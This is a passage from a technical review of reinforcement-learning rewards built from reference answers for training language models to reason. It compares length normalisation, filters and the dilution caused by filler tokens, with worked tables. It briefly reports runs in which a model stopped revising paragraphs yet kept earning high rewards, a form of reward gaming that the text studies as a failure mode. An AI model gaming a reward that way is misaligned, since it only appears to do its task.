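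Clipping can also prevent this cancellation. RLPR clips its reward, a gain in mean token probability, to between 0 and 1. Suppose three traces for a 50-token reference have gains of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06. Without the division by n, the gains would be 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and clipping would change them to 0.5, 1 and 1, so the best two traces would tie. The division can therefore change RLPR's update even with GRPO. Setting negative gains to 0, as Wang and colleagues do, preserves the cancellation because the results with and without the division still differ only by a factor of n.

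Yu and colleagues also discard prompts whose rewards vary too little. They use one threshold for all prompts, based on the average standard deviation over recent training steps. Suppose a batch is split evenly between 10-token and 400-token references, and the mean-based reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 for every prompt. Without the division by n, the standard deviation would be 0.5 for the short references and 20 for the long ones, an average of 10.25. A threshold at half the average would then remove every prompt with a short reference, whereas with the division it would remove none.

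### Adam and gradient clipping

Most training programs rescale the gradient again before they update the model. The optimizer Adam keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If every gradient becomes 40 times as large, so does the square root, and the step stays practically the same. Gradient-norm clipping shrinks the whole gradient to a fixed limit if its norm is larger. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use AdamW, a variant of Adam, and clip the gradient norm at 1.

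If all references had the same length, these steps would remove most of the difference between the total and the mean under RLOO. Some difference would remain if the loss had another term. For answers that a verifier could check, for example, Kwiatkowski and colleagues add a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.001, for drifting away from the original model. Dividing the reward by n makes that penalty n times stronger relative to the reward, and neither Adam nor clipping changes that ratio.

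Adam and clipping can't correct differences between prompts in the same batch, because they rescale the gradient only after the program has summed it over the prompts. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use eight prompts per batch. Suppose seven have 10-token references, one has a 400-token reference, and all eight trace terms would be equally large under the mean. Under the total, the prompt with the long reference accounts for 400/470, or 85%, of the summed size of the trace terms, compared with 12.5% under the mean.

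If one batch has only long references and the next only short ones, clipping reduces their gradients to the same size, provided both exceed the limit. Adam alone would not make them equal, because its running averages cover many batches, so a batch with unusually large gradients still causes a larger step.

### Dividing by the length of a generated response

Dividing by the reference length is easy to confuse with another division in GRPO's original loss, which divides each response's contribution by the number of tokens the model generated. This number differs between responses to the same prompt, so it does not cancel. If two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, every token gets a weight of −0.01 in the short response and −0.001 in the long one, so training discourages the long one less. Among correct responses, training reinforces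 each token more strongly in the short ones.

Liu and colleagues argue that this bias may explain part of the growth in response length that other researchers took as a sign of better reasoning. Dr. GRPO removes this division too, and in their experiments it kept wrong responses from getting steadily longer. Prignano and colleagues instead divide by the total number of generated tokens in the batch, and acknowledge that this also has a length bias. Training with a reference-answer reward involves the same choice about whether and how to divide by the length of the reasoning trace, however the reward combines the reference tokens.

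Length normalisation also appears in preference optimization, where a model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. In direct preference optimization (DPO), each response's score is the sum, over its tokens, of how much the log-probability has risen since training began. Because the two responses usually differ in length, their scores can differ even when the average gain per token is the same. If every token has gained 0.01, a 300-token response scores 3 and a 100-token response scores 1. Prignano and colleagues use the average over tokens for this reason.

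SimPO, a related method, scores a response by its mean log-probability under the current model. With a sum, a preferred response of 200 tokens averaging −0.5 would score −100, lower than a rejected one of 50 tokens averaging −1, which would score −50. With the mean, the preferred response scores higher. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that keeps the combined probability of the two responses steady, and normalises it for length because a response's probability falls exponentially with its length.

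In these methods, ranking by the sum can put the wrong candidate first, which is a strong reason to divide by length. That reason does not apply to reference-answer rewards, because the competing traces are all scored against the same reference. It would apply only if a prompt had several references of different lengths and the program scored different traces against different ones.

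## Which prompts and reference lengths dominate the gradient?

In the RLOO example, the total log-probability gave the 400-token prompt 40 times the weight of the 10-token prompt. This ratio follows from the assumption that a better trace raises the mean log-probability equally at both lengths. That is reasonable if good reasoning makes every token of the reference a little more likely. It fails if the reasoning only determines one number inside a long explanation, and in that case the mean log-probability, rather than the total, weights the two prompts very unequally.

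### Where in the reference a trace helps

The table compares two prompts, one with a 5-token reference and one with a 500-token reference. For each prompt, the model has written a good trace and a poor one. The algorithm does not standardise advantages, so the gap between the two traces' rewards sets the size of the trace term. The table gives these gaps in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A gain of 0.1 nats multiplies a probability by 1.105, and a gain of 2 nats by 7.4.

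| How the traces differ | Total, 5 tokens | Total, 500 tokens | Mean, 5 tokens | Mean, 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token gains 0.1 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One decisive token gains 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Every token changes at random, by about 0.1 | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.045 | 0.0045 |

The long reference accounts for 99% of the summed gaps under the total when every token gains, while the short reference accounts for 99% under the mean when one token gains.

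The last row gives the standard deviation of the gap when the tokens' changes are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Independent changes partly cancel, so the gap's standard deviation grows as √n under the total and shrinks as 1/√n under the mean. The prompt with the longer reference therefore has ten times the standard deviation of the other under the total, and a tenth of it under the mean. Dividing the total by √n would make the two equal, but none of the methods described so far does this.

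Real tokens are not independent, because a trace that makes the start of a sentence likely often does the same for the rest. Xu and colleagues work out the variance of an average over n tokens when each token has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ:

Var(mean) = σ² · (1/n + ρ(1 − 1/n))

As n grows, this variance levels off at ρσ² instead of falling to zero. With a correlation of 0.1, the spread under the mean is 0.053 for 5 tokens and 0.032 for 500. Under the total, it is 0.26 for 5 tokens and 16 for 500. Even weak correlation therefore makes long references behave much more like the first row.

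The mean log-probability suits references that good reasoning improves throughout, such as an essay in which every sentence depends on the plan. The total suits references in which a fixed amount of content depends on the reasoning, however much text surrounds it. (The mean token probability and the geometric mean also average over the reference, so a single decisive token counts for less in a long reference under them too.)

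Xu and colleagues provide some evidence about which case is more common. They inspected tens of prompts from four datasets for reasoning-dependent tokens, whose probability changes markedly with the trace. Reference lengths averaged 6 tokens for FinQA (short numerical answers about finance), 258 for ParaRev (revisions of paragraphs from scientific papers) and 1,204 for ContractNLI (legal contracts). Reasoning-dependent tokens made up about 2–3% of the long references, and often less than 1% in ContractNLI, while most tokens in the FinQA references were informative.

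To compare the scores roughly, suppose that 4 tokens depend on the reasoning in FinQA, 6 in ParaRev and 12 in ContractNLI, and that a good trace raises the log-probability of each by 2 nats. The total then rises by 8, 12 and 24 nats, and the mean by 1.33, 0.047 and 0.020. The total's gain varies threefold across the datasets and the mean's 67-fold, so with these numbers the total treats different lengths more evenly. Small gains on the remaining tokens could change this. If the other 1,192 tokens of a ContractNLI reference each gained 0.01 nats, they would add 12 nats to its total.

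### Weighting tokens or weighting answers

Averaging the total log-probability over the dataset's prompts weights every reference token equally, so a 500-token answer counts 100 times as much as a 5-token answer. If we average the mean log-probability instead, both answers count equally, and each token in the short answer has 100 times the weight of a token in the long one.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues define two evaluation metrics that differ in this way. Their per-token log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of all reference tokens in the dataset, divided by the number of tokens. Their per-answer log-probability averages within each answer, then across answers. Suppose a dataset has only the two references above, and the average log-probability of a token is −2 in the short one and −1 in the long one. The per-token metric is −1.01 and the per-answer metric is −1.5. If training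 raises the short reference's average to −1, the per-token metric rises by 0.01 and the per-answer metric by 0.5.

A model can therefore look better or worse depending on which metric a researcher reports. For their long-answer datasets, Kwiatkowski and colleagues report the per-answer version and compute perplexity from it. The per-answer version uses the same weighting as the mean log-probability reward.

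The difference becomes large when a training set mixes tasks. Xu and colleagues trained a separate model on each of their four datasets, but suppose a laboratory trained one model on equal numbers of prompts from all four. The fourth dataset, RaR-Medicine, contains medical questions with reference answers averaging 116 tokens.

| Dataset | Average reference length | Share if tokens count equally | Share if answers count equally |
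|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | 6 | 0.4% | 25% |
| RaR-Medicine | 116 | 7% | 25% |
| ParaRev | 258 | 16% | 25% |
| ContractNLI | 1,204 | 76% | 25% |

These shares describe the weights in the answer term. In the trace term, a prompt's influence also depends on how much its traces differ, so a dataset with many tokens may still contribute little.

### Hard prompts on the two scales

A prompt's influence also depends on how probable its reference already is. The simplest case is a one-token reference, for which the sequence probability, the geometric mean and the mean token probability are equal.

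| Poor trace → good trace | Gap in log-probability | Gap in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 → 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.009 |
| 0.5 → 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 → 0.99 | 0.095 | 0.09 |

The nearly impossible reference has about 13 times the gap of the middling one on the log scale, but about one eleventh of it on the probability scale. The easy reference has nearly the same gap on both scales, so the scales differ mainly on hard prompts.

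Differences between log rewards depend only on the ratios between probabilities. If every trace in a group became 1,000 times less likely to produce the reference, the gaps in total log-probability would stay the same, and so would JEPO's unscaled advantages, but the sequence probability's advantages would shrink by a factor of 1,000. Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore expect a model that starts with almost no chance of producing the reference to learn nothing from the sequence probability.

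*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses the same contrast for tasks with a verifier. If p is the model's chance of solving a problem, ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average of p, while maximum likelihood raises the average of log p. Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, maximum likelihood multiplies each problem's gradient by 1/p. This weight is 100 at a success rate of 1% and 2 at 50%. GRPO's weight, with large groups, is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10 at success rates of both 1% and 99%.

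These weights multiply ∇p, which is small when a problem is very hard or very easy. We can include this effect by assuming that a single logit controls the success rate, a simplification *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* also uses. The gradient on that logit is then each weight multiplied by p(1 − p).

| Success rate | Ordinary reinforcement learning | GRPO, large groups | Maximum likelihood |
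|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning and GRPO both give the most weight to problems that the model solves half the time, although GRPO's weighting varies less with the solve rate. Maximum likelihood gives the most weight to the hardest problems.

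With a verifier, the model has to solve a hard problem at least once before it can learn from it. MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, averages the gradients of only the successful attempts, which approximates maximum likelihood more closely as the number of attempts grows. But with N attempts, a problem's expected weight cannot exceed N. If the success rate is 0.1%, a problem gets a weight of about 8 with eight attempts, compared with 1,000 under exact maximum likelihood. A reference-answer reward does not have this limit, because the program can compute the reference's log-probability after any trace, successful or not.

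*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports that MaxRL beat RLOO and GRPO on every model and task tested, and got results comparable to GRPO's with up to 20 times less sampling at test time. This supports giving hard problems more weight, but the finding applies only partly to reference-answer rewards. The closest counterpart for those rewards is JEPO, which also targets the logarithm of an average probability.

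A low probability for one reference string is also weaker evidence that a problem is hard than a low success rate under a verifier, which means that the model rarely gets the problem right. A reference can be improbable because the problem is hard, because the answer uses unusual wording, or because it is long, even if the model predicts every token well.

The reference may even be wrong. Suppose a dataset gives 7 as the answer to the apples problem, whose correct answer is 6. The model gives the token 7 a probability of 0.001 after a trace with correct reasoning and 0.01 after a muddled one. The muddled trace scores higher on both scales, but the gap is 2.30 on the log scale and 0.009 on the probability scale. A log reward helps the model start learning from hard prompts, but it also makes errors like this one more harmful.

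### Equal weight for every prompt

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes these differences in scale, including the factor n, from the trace term. With two traces per prompt, all three pairs in the one-token table get advantages of +1 and −1, whichever scale the reward uses.

Standardising also magnifies trivial differences between traces. Four traces with mean token probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 get standardised advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and so do four traces at 0.8001, 0.8002, 0.8003 and 0.8004.

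Xu and colleagues saw the effect of this in their paragraph-revision task. In some groups, no response made a meaningful revision, yet the traces still received clearly different advantages. In some runs, the model eventually stopped revising paragraphs but kept earning high rewards. They attribute the collapse partly to standardisation and partly to a reward that did not check the final answers.

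Verifiers partly avoid this problem, because groups with tied scores contribute nothing. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* uses solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems in the Big-Math dataset to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would tie. Even so, very easy and very hard problems contribute 24.7% of the gradient with standardising, compared with 13.9% without it.

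With a reference-answer reward, nearly every group contributes to the gradient at full strength. Some of the groups a verifier would leave out contain useful information, such as when the probability of a hard answer rises from 0.001 to 0.01, but others contain only noise.

Piao and Park compared the two kinds of reward on the same training data, which had short answers. A model trained with right-or-wrong rewards averaged 31.48 on seven mathematics and science tests and 34.56 on four general tests. One trained with a likelihood reward averaged 31.49 and 36.37. Including the extra groups evidently did no serious harm there, but the gain on general tests may have come from the likelihood reward also separating traces that a verifier would score the same.

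For right-or-wrong rewards, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO's objective always rises with each problem's success rate. Standardising the rewards therefore changes only how much weight progress on each problem gets relative to the others.

### RLPR's filter

If every remaining prompt counts equally, it matters more which prompts remain. DAPO, a variant of GRPO for verifier rewards, discards groups in which every attempt gets the same score. With a reference-answer reward, the filter needs a threshold instead.

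In RLPR, Yu and colleagues remove prompts whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation must be small when a prompt's traces all score near 0 or all score near 1. Removing these prompts is therefore similar to removing problems that the model always or never solves, but it doesn't require deciding which score counts as correct. The threshold is 0.5 times the recent average standard deviation, because a fixed threshold would become too strict or too loose as training changes the typical spread.

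This argument relies on the probability scale. For example, the threshold could be half the average standard deviation for the one-token prompts whose probabilities were 0.001 and 0.01 in one case and 0.5 and 0.6 in the other.

| Reward | Hard prompt | Middling prompt | Threshold | Prompt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0045 | 0.05 | 0.014 | Hard |
| Log-probability | 1.15 | 0.091 | 0.31 | Middling |

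The same rule removes opposite kinds of prompts depending on the score. With the mean token probability, GRPO's standardisation removes the preference against nearly impossible references. The filter restores this preference, but by keeping or dropping each prompt entirely.

The filter can also select by length. Suppose a good trace raises the probability of one decisive token from 0.1 to 0.74, a gain of 2 nats, and changes nothing else. The gap in mean token probability is 0.128 for a 5-token reference and 0.00128 for a 500-token one. If these were the only two prompts, the filter would drop the long one, even though the trace matters just as much to its answer.

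When Yu and colleagues trained without the filter, the score fell by 2.9 points on TheoremQA and 1.4 points on Minerva. The filter therefore seems to help, but the experiment does not show which of the removed prompts harmed training. Yu and colleagues had already used GPT-4.1 to remove prompts that were too easy, so the filter may have acted mainly on hard prompts, noisy ones and those that became easy during training.

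### DRO's filter

DRO, the method of Xu and colleagues, filters prompts using the reference tokens whose probabilities vary most. Before training, it scores every prompt once with the starting model. It computes the standard deviation of each reference token's probability across the traces, then averages the highest tenth of these values to get the prompt's score. It keeps roughly the top tenth of prompts, plus a small further share to preserve hard cases. In the experiments, this left 18% of ParaRev, 16% of RaR-Medicine, 12.5% of FinQA and 200 of ContractNLI's 330 examples.

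DRO scores prompts only once, so a prompt that looks uninformative at the start stays out unless it belongs to that further share. RLPR recalculates the spread during training, so a prompt it drops at one step can return later if the model's traces begin to differ.

Adding DRO's filter to the rest of the method raised the win rate against the untrained model from 61.6% to 63.7% on ParaRev and from 56.1% to 57.6% on RaR-Medicine. It also raised the ContractNLI score from 80.8 to 84.5 and FinQA accuracy from 67.1% to 68.4%. Xu and colleagues report that training on whole unfiltered datasets eventually made the model collapse. They selected checkpoints by validation reward, so the filter may stabilise training more than the final scores suggest.

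In an appendix, they compare their filter with one they attribute to RLPR. Both runs used DRO's reward, which gives more weight to reference tokens whose probabilities vary across traces, but left out DRO's separate checks on final answers.

| Filter | Win rate on ParaRev | Win rate on RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 54.2% |
| Variance over all tokens | 58.6% | 55.2% |
| Variance over the top tenth of tokens | 59.8% | 55.7% |

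DRO's filter did better on both datasets, but by only 1.2 and 0.5 points. ParaRev's test set has about 2,400 examples, which gives each win rate a standard error of about 1 point, so the differences could be due to chance.

The comparison may also not have used RLPR's actual filter. Xu and colleagues describe that filter as averaging the variances of all the reference tokens, whereas Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities first and then measure how much that average varies between traces. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a 500-token reference has 10 reasoning-dependent tokens, each with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 490 filler tokens, each with a standard deviation of 0.02 because the model predicts them about equally well whatever the trace. A second reference consists of 500 such filler tokens. A good filter should score the first reference much higher.

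| Measure | With 10 reasoning-dependent tokens | Filler only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation, top tenth of tokens | 0.076 | 0.020 | 3.8 |
| Average standard deviation, all tokens | 0.026 | 0.020 | 1.3 |
| Standard deviation of the mean, filler tokens vary independently | 0.0061 | 0.0009 | 6.8 |
| Standard deviation of the mean, filler tokens rise and fall together | 0.0205 | 0.0200 | 1.02 |

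The last two rows follow RLPR's definition and assume that the 10 reasoning-dependent tokens rise and fall together, independently of the filler. If the filler tokens vary independently of one another, their fluctuations mostly cancel in the mean, so RLPR's filter separates the two references better than DRO's. If the filler tokens rise and fall together, RLPR's filter barely separates the references. DRO's measure gives the same ratio in both cases, which is a better reason to prefer it for long references than the small differences in win rate.

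## How do predictable filler tokens dilute or inflate the reward?

Most tokens in a long reference answer are easy to predict. Wang and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is zero when a model is certain of the next token and grows as it spreads probability over more alternatives. Across the reference tokens, the median entropy of a fine-tuned model's predictions was 0.125, equivalent to giving one of two possible tokens a probability of about 97%. The distribution has a long tail of tokens that the model was very unsure about.

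An easy token is not necessarily filler. The fine-tuned model made its predictions without a reasoning trace, so the entropies do not show which tokens' predictions a trace would change. A hard token might be a number that good reasoning would determine, or a choice of wording that no reasoning could predict.

Filler in the ContractNLI references, which average 1,204 tokens, comes from formatting and quoted text. Each reference is a structured file with 17 labels and passages quoted from the contract as evidence. Each label marks a claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned by the contract. If each label has one decisive token, those tokens make up 1.4% of an average reference. The brackets and field names barely change from one contract to the next, and once a quotation has begun, the model can mostly copy the rest from the contract.

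Other tokens become predictable because the model scores them with the correct earlier tokens in its context. Xu and colleagues give the example of a question about who scored a goal, where the reference answer is "Lionel Messi". If the trace names the wrong player, "Lionel" is unlikely, but "Messi" is very likely after "Lionel". If the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.99, the mean token probability is 0.52, although the model would produce the right name only 5% of the time.

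### What nine filler tokens do to the score

Suppose the decisive token of a reference has a probability of 0.9 after a good trace and 0.1 after a bad one. The table compares a reference that has only this token with one that adds nine filler tokens, each with a probability of 0.99 after either trace.

| Reward | Good, alone | Bad, alone | Gap | Good, with filler | Bad, with filler | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
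| Mean token probability | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.11 | −2.30 | 2.20 | −0.02 | −0.24 | 0.22 |
| Total log-probability | −0.11 | −2.30 | 2.20 | −0.20 | −2.39 | 2.20 |
| Geometric-mean probability | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Sequence probability | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |

The filler dilutes the reward by shrinking the gap between the traces' scores, by a factor of ten for the mean token probability and the mean log-probability. It also inflates the reward by raising the scores. The bad trace's mean token probability rises from 0.10 to 0.90, even though the model would still get the decisive token wrong nine times out of ten. With 99 filler tokens instead of nine, the mean token probability would be 0.989 for the good trace and 0.981 for the bad one.

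The total log-probability seems to avoid both effects. Its gap stays at 2.20, and its level falls slightly because every filler token adds a small negative number.

### When inflation matters and when dilution does

Inflation that is the same for every trace does not change which traces RLOO or GRPO favours, because both subtract the group average. It can mislead when someone uses the raw score. A researcher may take a mean token probability of 0.90 as evidence that the model reasons well, and a rising curve may only show that the model has become better at predicting filler. If the baseline is a moving average over all prompts, every trace for a reference full of filler looks like a success. Subtracting the no-trace baseline removes much of this inflation, since filler raises that score too.

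Inflation may also help explain the collapse Xu and colleagues saw in paragraph revision, where models stopped revising but kept earning high rewards. A revised paragraph usually repeats much of the original, which is in the prompt, so the model can predict much of the reference by copying.

Dilution does no harm under GRPO if nothing else varies. With only the two traces in the example, the standardised advantages are +1 and −1 with or without the filler. Under RLOO, making the gap ten times smaller also makes the trace term for that prompt ten times smaller, so the term is weaker relative to those for prompts with less filler.

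The harm is greater when other parts of the reward also differ between traces. In the 100-token version of the example, the gap in mean token probability is 0.008, so a length penalty that differs by 0.02 between the traces can reverse their order. Standardising the rewards afterwards preserves the wrong order.

An early experiment by Xu and colleagues may show this kind of dilution. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on ParaRev with a reward that pooled all the reference tokens and a penalty for answers whose length differed from the reference's. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the model's revisions to its own 47.9% of the time when the penalty was relaxed and 31.1% when it was strict, compared with 43.8% for the untrained model. Xu and colleagues suggest that strict length control suppressed effective reasoning. A diluted reward would let the penalty dominate more easily, but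 the experiment does not isolate that cause.

### Why the total log-probability is diluted too

In practice, the probabilities of filler tokens vary a little from trace to trace. Suppose the good and bad traces' log-probabilities for each filler token differ at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1. This is too much for tokens at 0.99, whose log-probability can rise by only 0.01, but reasonable for tokens around 0.8. The signal is the decisive token's log-probability, which is still 2.20 nats higher under the good trace than under the bad one, and the noise is the combined differences on the filler tokens.

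| Reference length | Signal and noise, total | Signal and noise, mean | Ratio | Bad trace scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 2.20 and 0.30 | 0.220 and 0.030 | 7.3 | Almost never |
| 100 tokens | 2.20 and 0.99 | 0.0220 and 0.0099 | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| 400 tokens | 2.20 and 2.00 | 0.0055 and 0.0050 | 1.1 | 14% |
| 1,000 tokens | 2.20 and 3.16 | 0.0022 and 0.0032 | 0.7 | 24% |

As filler tokens are added to the reference, the signal in the total log-probability stays the same while the noise grows. Both shrink in the mean log-probability, but the signal shrinks faster. The signal-to-noise ratio is the same for both scores because the mean divides signal and noise by the same reference length. The total therefore preserves the size of the gap between the two traces but misranks them as often as the mean does.

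The last column assumes normally distributed noise that is independent across tokens. If the noise instead has a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of filler tokens, the bad trace scores higher 25% of the time at 100 tokens, 43% at 400 and 47% at 1,000, which is close to chance.

Random errors like these slow training but tend to cancel over many prompts, unlike consistent differences. Suppose traces written in the same tone as the reference raise the log-probability of every filler token by 0.01 nats. Over 400 tokens that adds 4 nats, more than the decisive token contributes, so training would reinforce the tone.

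### How quickly the signal fades

Xu and colleagues derive how fast dilution sets in. They write xᵢⱼ for the model's certainty about reference token j after trace i, and average it over the t tokens of the reference:

mᵢ = (xᵢ₁ + … + xᵢₜ) / t

One token carries the signal, and a good trace raises it by δ. This raises the average by δ/t. The signal token has variance σ*² across traces, and each of the other t − 1 tokens has a small variance σ₀². If the tokens vary independently, the variance of the average is

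Var(mᵢ) = (σ*² + (t − 1)σ₀²) / t² ≈ σ₀² / t for large t.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is about σ₀/√t. The good trace's standardised score is therefore

zᵢ ≈ (δ/t) / (σ₀/√t) = δ / (σ₀√t).

A reference four times as long halves the score. If the noise tokens have a positive correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the average levels off at σ₀√ρ instead of continuing to shrink, as the variance formula in the previous section showed. The signal still shrinks as 1/t, so

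zᵢ ≈ δ / (σ₀√ρ · t),

and a reference four times as long cuts the score to a quarter.

The derivation uses only means and variances, so it holds whether x is a probability or a log-probability. It also holds for totals, which give the same standardised scores.

These approximations apply only when the filler's noise outweighs the signal token's variance, σ*². In the 2.20-nat example, with half the group's traces good and half bad, that takes about 240 filler tokens if they vary independently and about 45 if their correlation is 0.1. In shorter references the signal token still dominates the score, so dilution is mild for answers of a few words. Wang and colleagues report that the references in RLPR's training data averaged only 12.5 tokens.

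The derivation also assumes that a longer reference adds only filler. If a fixed share f of the tokens depends on the reasoning, and the probabilities of those tokens rise and fall together, the signal in the average is fδ rather than δ/t. With independent noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is fδ√t/σ₀, which increases with length. With correlated noise, it approaches fδ/(σ₀√ρ), which does not depend on length. A long reference essay therefore need not suffer from dilution if good reasoning makes tokens throughout it more probable.

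The datasets of Xu and colleagues seem to lie between these cases. ContractNLI references are almost five times as long as ParaRev's but have a smaller share of reasoning-dependent tokens, so the number of such tokens grows more slowly than the length. With the noise in the example and a correlation of 0.1, a long reference's score would correlate at about 0.78 with its reasoning-dependent tokens if they made up 2.5% of it, but only at about 0.44 if they made up 1%.

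### Style tokens

Filler tokens predicted with near certainty add fairly little noise to the reward. Unlikely tokens that depend on style can add much more, especially on a log scale. Suppose the ten-token reference gets an eleventh token, an unusual word with a probability of 0.001 after the bad trace and 0.0001 after the good one.

| Reward | Good trace | Bad trace | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
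| Total log-probability | −9.41 | −9.30 | Bad |
| Mean log-probability | −0.855 | −0.846 | Bad |
| Mean token probability | 0.892 | 0.819 | Good |

The bad trace gains 2.30 nats on the style token, slightly more than the 2.20 nats it loses on the decisive token. The sequence probability and geometric mean therefore also rank the bad trace higher. In the mean token probability, the same tenfold difference on the style token changes the score by only 0.0009 divided by 11, or about 0.00008.

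The source of the noise therefore determines which reward it affects more. Log rewards are less affected by filler tokens close to certainty, because a small change in such a token's probability is almost the same size on both scales, while the decisive token contributes 2.20 on the log scale and only 0.80 on the probability scale. Suppose a reference has 99 filler tokens at about 0.97, and their probabilities differ between the traces with a standard deviation of 0.02. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 11 for a log reward and 4 for the mean token probability. Adding three style tokens with probabilities near 0.001, whose log-probabilities differ with a standard deviation of 1, cuts the log reward's ratio to 1.3 but leaves the ratio for the mean token probability at about 4.

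Style tokens can vary even more than this. Xu and colleagues describe rare stylistic tokens whose log-probabilities vary between about −4 and −25 from trace to trace, a range of about 21 nats for one token. If a good trace raised six reasoning-dependent tokens by 2 nats each, as in the rough calculation for ParaRev in the previous section, the total gain of 12 nats would not offset a 21-nat drop on one style token.

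The expected answer format can similarly distort the probability of the decisive token itself. Wang and colleagues print several models' traces for a question about when Louis Braille died, with the reference answer "1852". The model trained with the mean token probability produced a trace proposing "March 6, 1852", but then gave the reference a probability of only 0.0375, presumably because it put more probability on an answer starting with the month. The model trained with the geometric mean produced a trace stating that Braille died in 1852, and still gave the reference only 0.135. A fine-tuned model with no trace gave it 0.308. These models were trained differently, so the figures don't measure the effect of the traces alone, but they show that a trace can contain the right answer and still score poorly.

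### A simulation of dilution

Xu and colleagues also simulated dilution. They used the prompts they had inspected by hand to get typical means and standard deviations for reasoning-dependent tokens and for all other tokens.

Each simulated reference had between 25 and 750 tokens, with every length equally likely. For each reference, they drew token certainties for 16 traces from normal distributions, combined each trace's certainties into a reward and computed the advantages. They then measured the correlation between the advantages and the standardised scores of the reasoning-dependent tokens, where 1 would mean that the reward captured those tokens perfectly. They varied the share of reasoning-dependent tokens and ran 5,000 trials for each setting.

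DRO's weighted reward tracked the reasoning-dependent tokens best, followed by the mean token probability and then the mean log-probability. The order of the two unweighted rewards fits the arithmetic for style tokens, whose large swings count for much more on a log scale.

The simulation is weaker evidence for the weighted reward. Its reasoning-dependent tokens vary most by construction, so a reward that favours variable tokens is bound to give them more weight. In real references, tokens can also vary a lot because of style.

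The simulation also favours the unweighted rewards by assuming that reasoning-dependent tokens rise and fall together, so their signals add up in the average. Xu and colleagues note that real ones often may not, in which case plain averaging would do worse.

### Sixteen revisions ranked by hand

The same paper includes a case study of a real ParaRev prompt, which gives the model reviewers' comments to address. Xu and colleagues sampled 16 outputs and ranked them by hand on how well they addressed the relevant comments and matched the reference revision. They then computed GRPO advantages from the total log-probability of the reference.

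The advantages correlated only weakly with the ranking. In one of the better outputs, the trace identified that an overview in Section 4 had moved earlier in the paper, and the model restructured the paragraph accordingly but left out the section numbers. In a worse output, the model gave up, but its trace got a higher advantage than the better one.

Only three reference tokens had log-probabilities that varied clearly with the quality of the reasoning: "gives", "existing" and a full stop. Someone choosing important tokens by their meaning would probably not have picked the full stop. Most of the other tokens had similar log-probabilities after every trace, and Xu and colleagues conclude that these tokens obscured the signal from the three informative ones.

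However, the better trace lost mainly because it made a single token, the "2" of a section number, less likely. This resembles the style-token example more than the gradual build-up of noise in the derivation. The "2" did carry some real signal, since the better output left out the section numbers, but the reward gave this small flaw more weight than the restructuring. The case also shows that the total log-probability can misrank traces in practice, although it is only one prompt, and the researchers who proposed the alternative reward did the ranking.

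### The same problem outside reasoning training

Researchers met this problem earlier in model cascades, where a small model answers most questions and passes the hard ones to a larger model. The system has to combine the small model's uncertainty about each token into one number for the whole answer. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) tests simple ways of doing this against rules that learn from the individual token values. The learned rules did significantly better on a range of language tasks with FLAN-T5 models. Part of that advantage may not carry over to a reference-answer reward, because the cascade has to compare answers of different lengths and the reward does not.

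*RLP* (2025), a method for adding reasoning to pretraining, avoids pooling tokens. The model writes a short thought before predicting the next token of an ordinary text, and the reward is how much the thought raises that token's log-probability compared with a prediction made without it. In our example, a thought before a decisive token gets the full 2.20 nats regardless of how much filler surrounds it, while a thought before a filler token gets almost nothing. But the model has to sample several thoughts for every position it trains on, whereas a reference-answer reward scores the whole answer after a single trace.

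## What changes when the reward is a gain over a baseline or over the previous step?

A predictable reference answer gets a high score even after a useless trace. Several methods therefore reward the gain in the score rather than the score itself. Some score the reference once without any reasoning and subtract this no-trace baseline from each trace's score. Others divide the trace into steps and subtract the score before each step from the score after it. The two subtractions have very different effects because the no-trace baseline is the same for every trace of a prompt, while the scores at earlier steps depend on the trace.

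### What the no-trace baseline removes

In the earlier filler example, the decisive token has probability 0.9 after a good trace and 0.1 after a bad one, while the nine filler tokens stay at 0.99. Suppose the decisive token has probability 0.3 without a trace. The mean token probabilities are then as follows.

| | Decisive token alone | With nine filler tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No-trace baseline | 0.30 | 0.921 |
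| Score, good trace | 0.90 | 0.981 |
| Score, bad trace | 0.10 | 0.901 |
| Gain, good trace | +0.60 | +0.060 |
| Gain, bad trace | −0.20 | −0.020 |
| Gap between traces | 0.80 | 0.080 |

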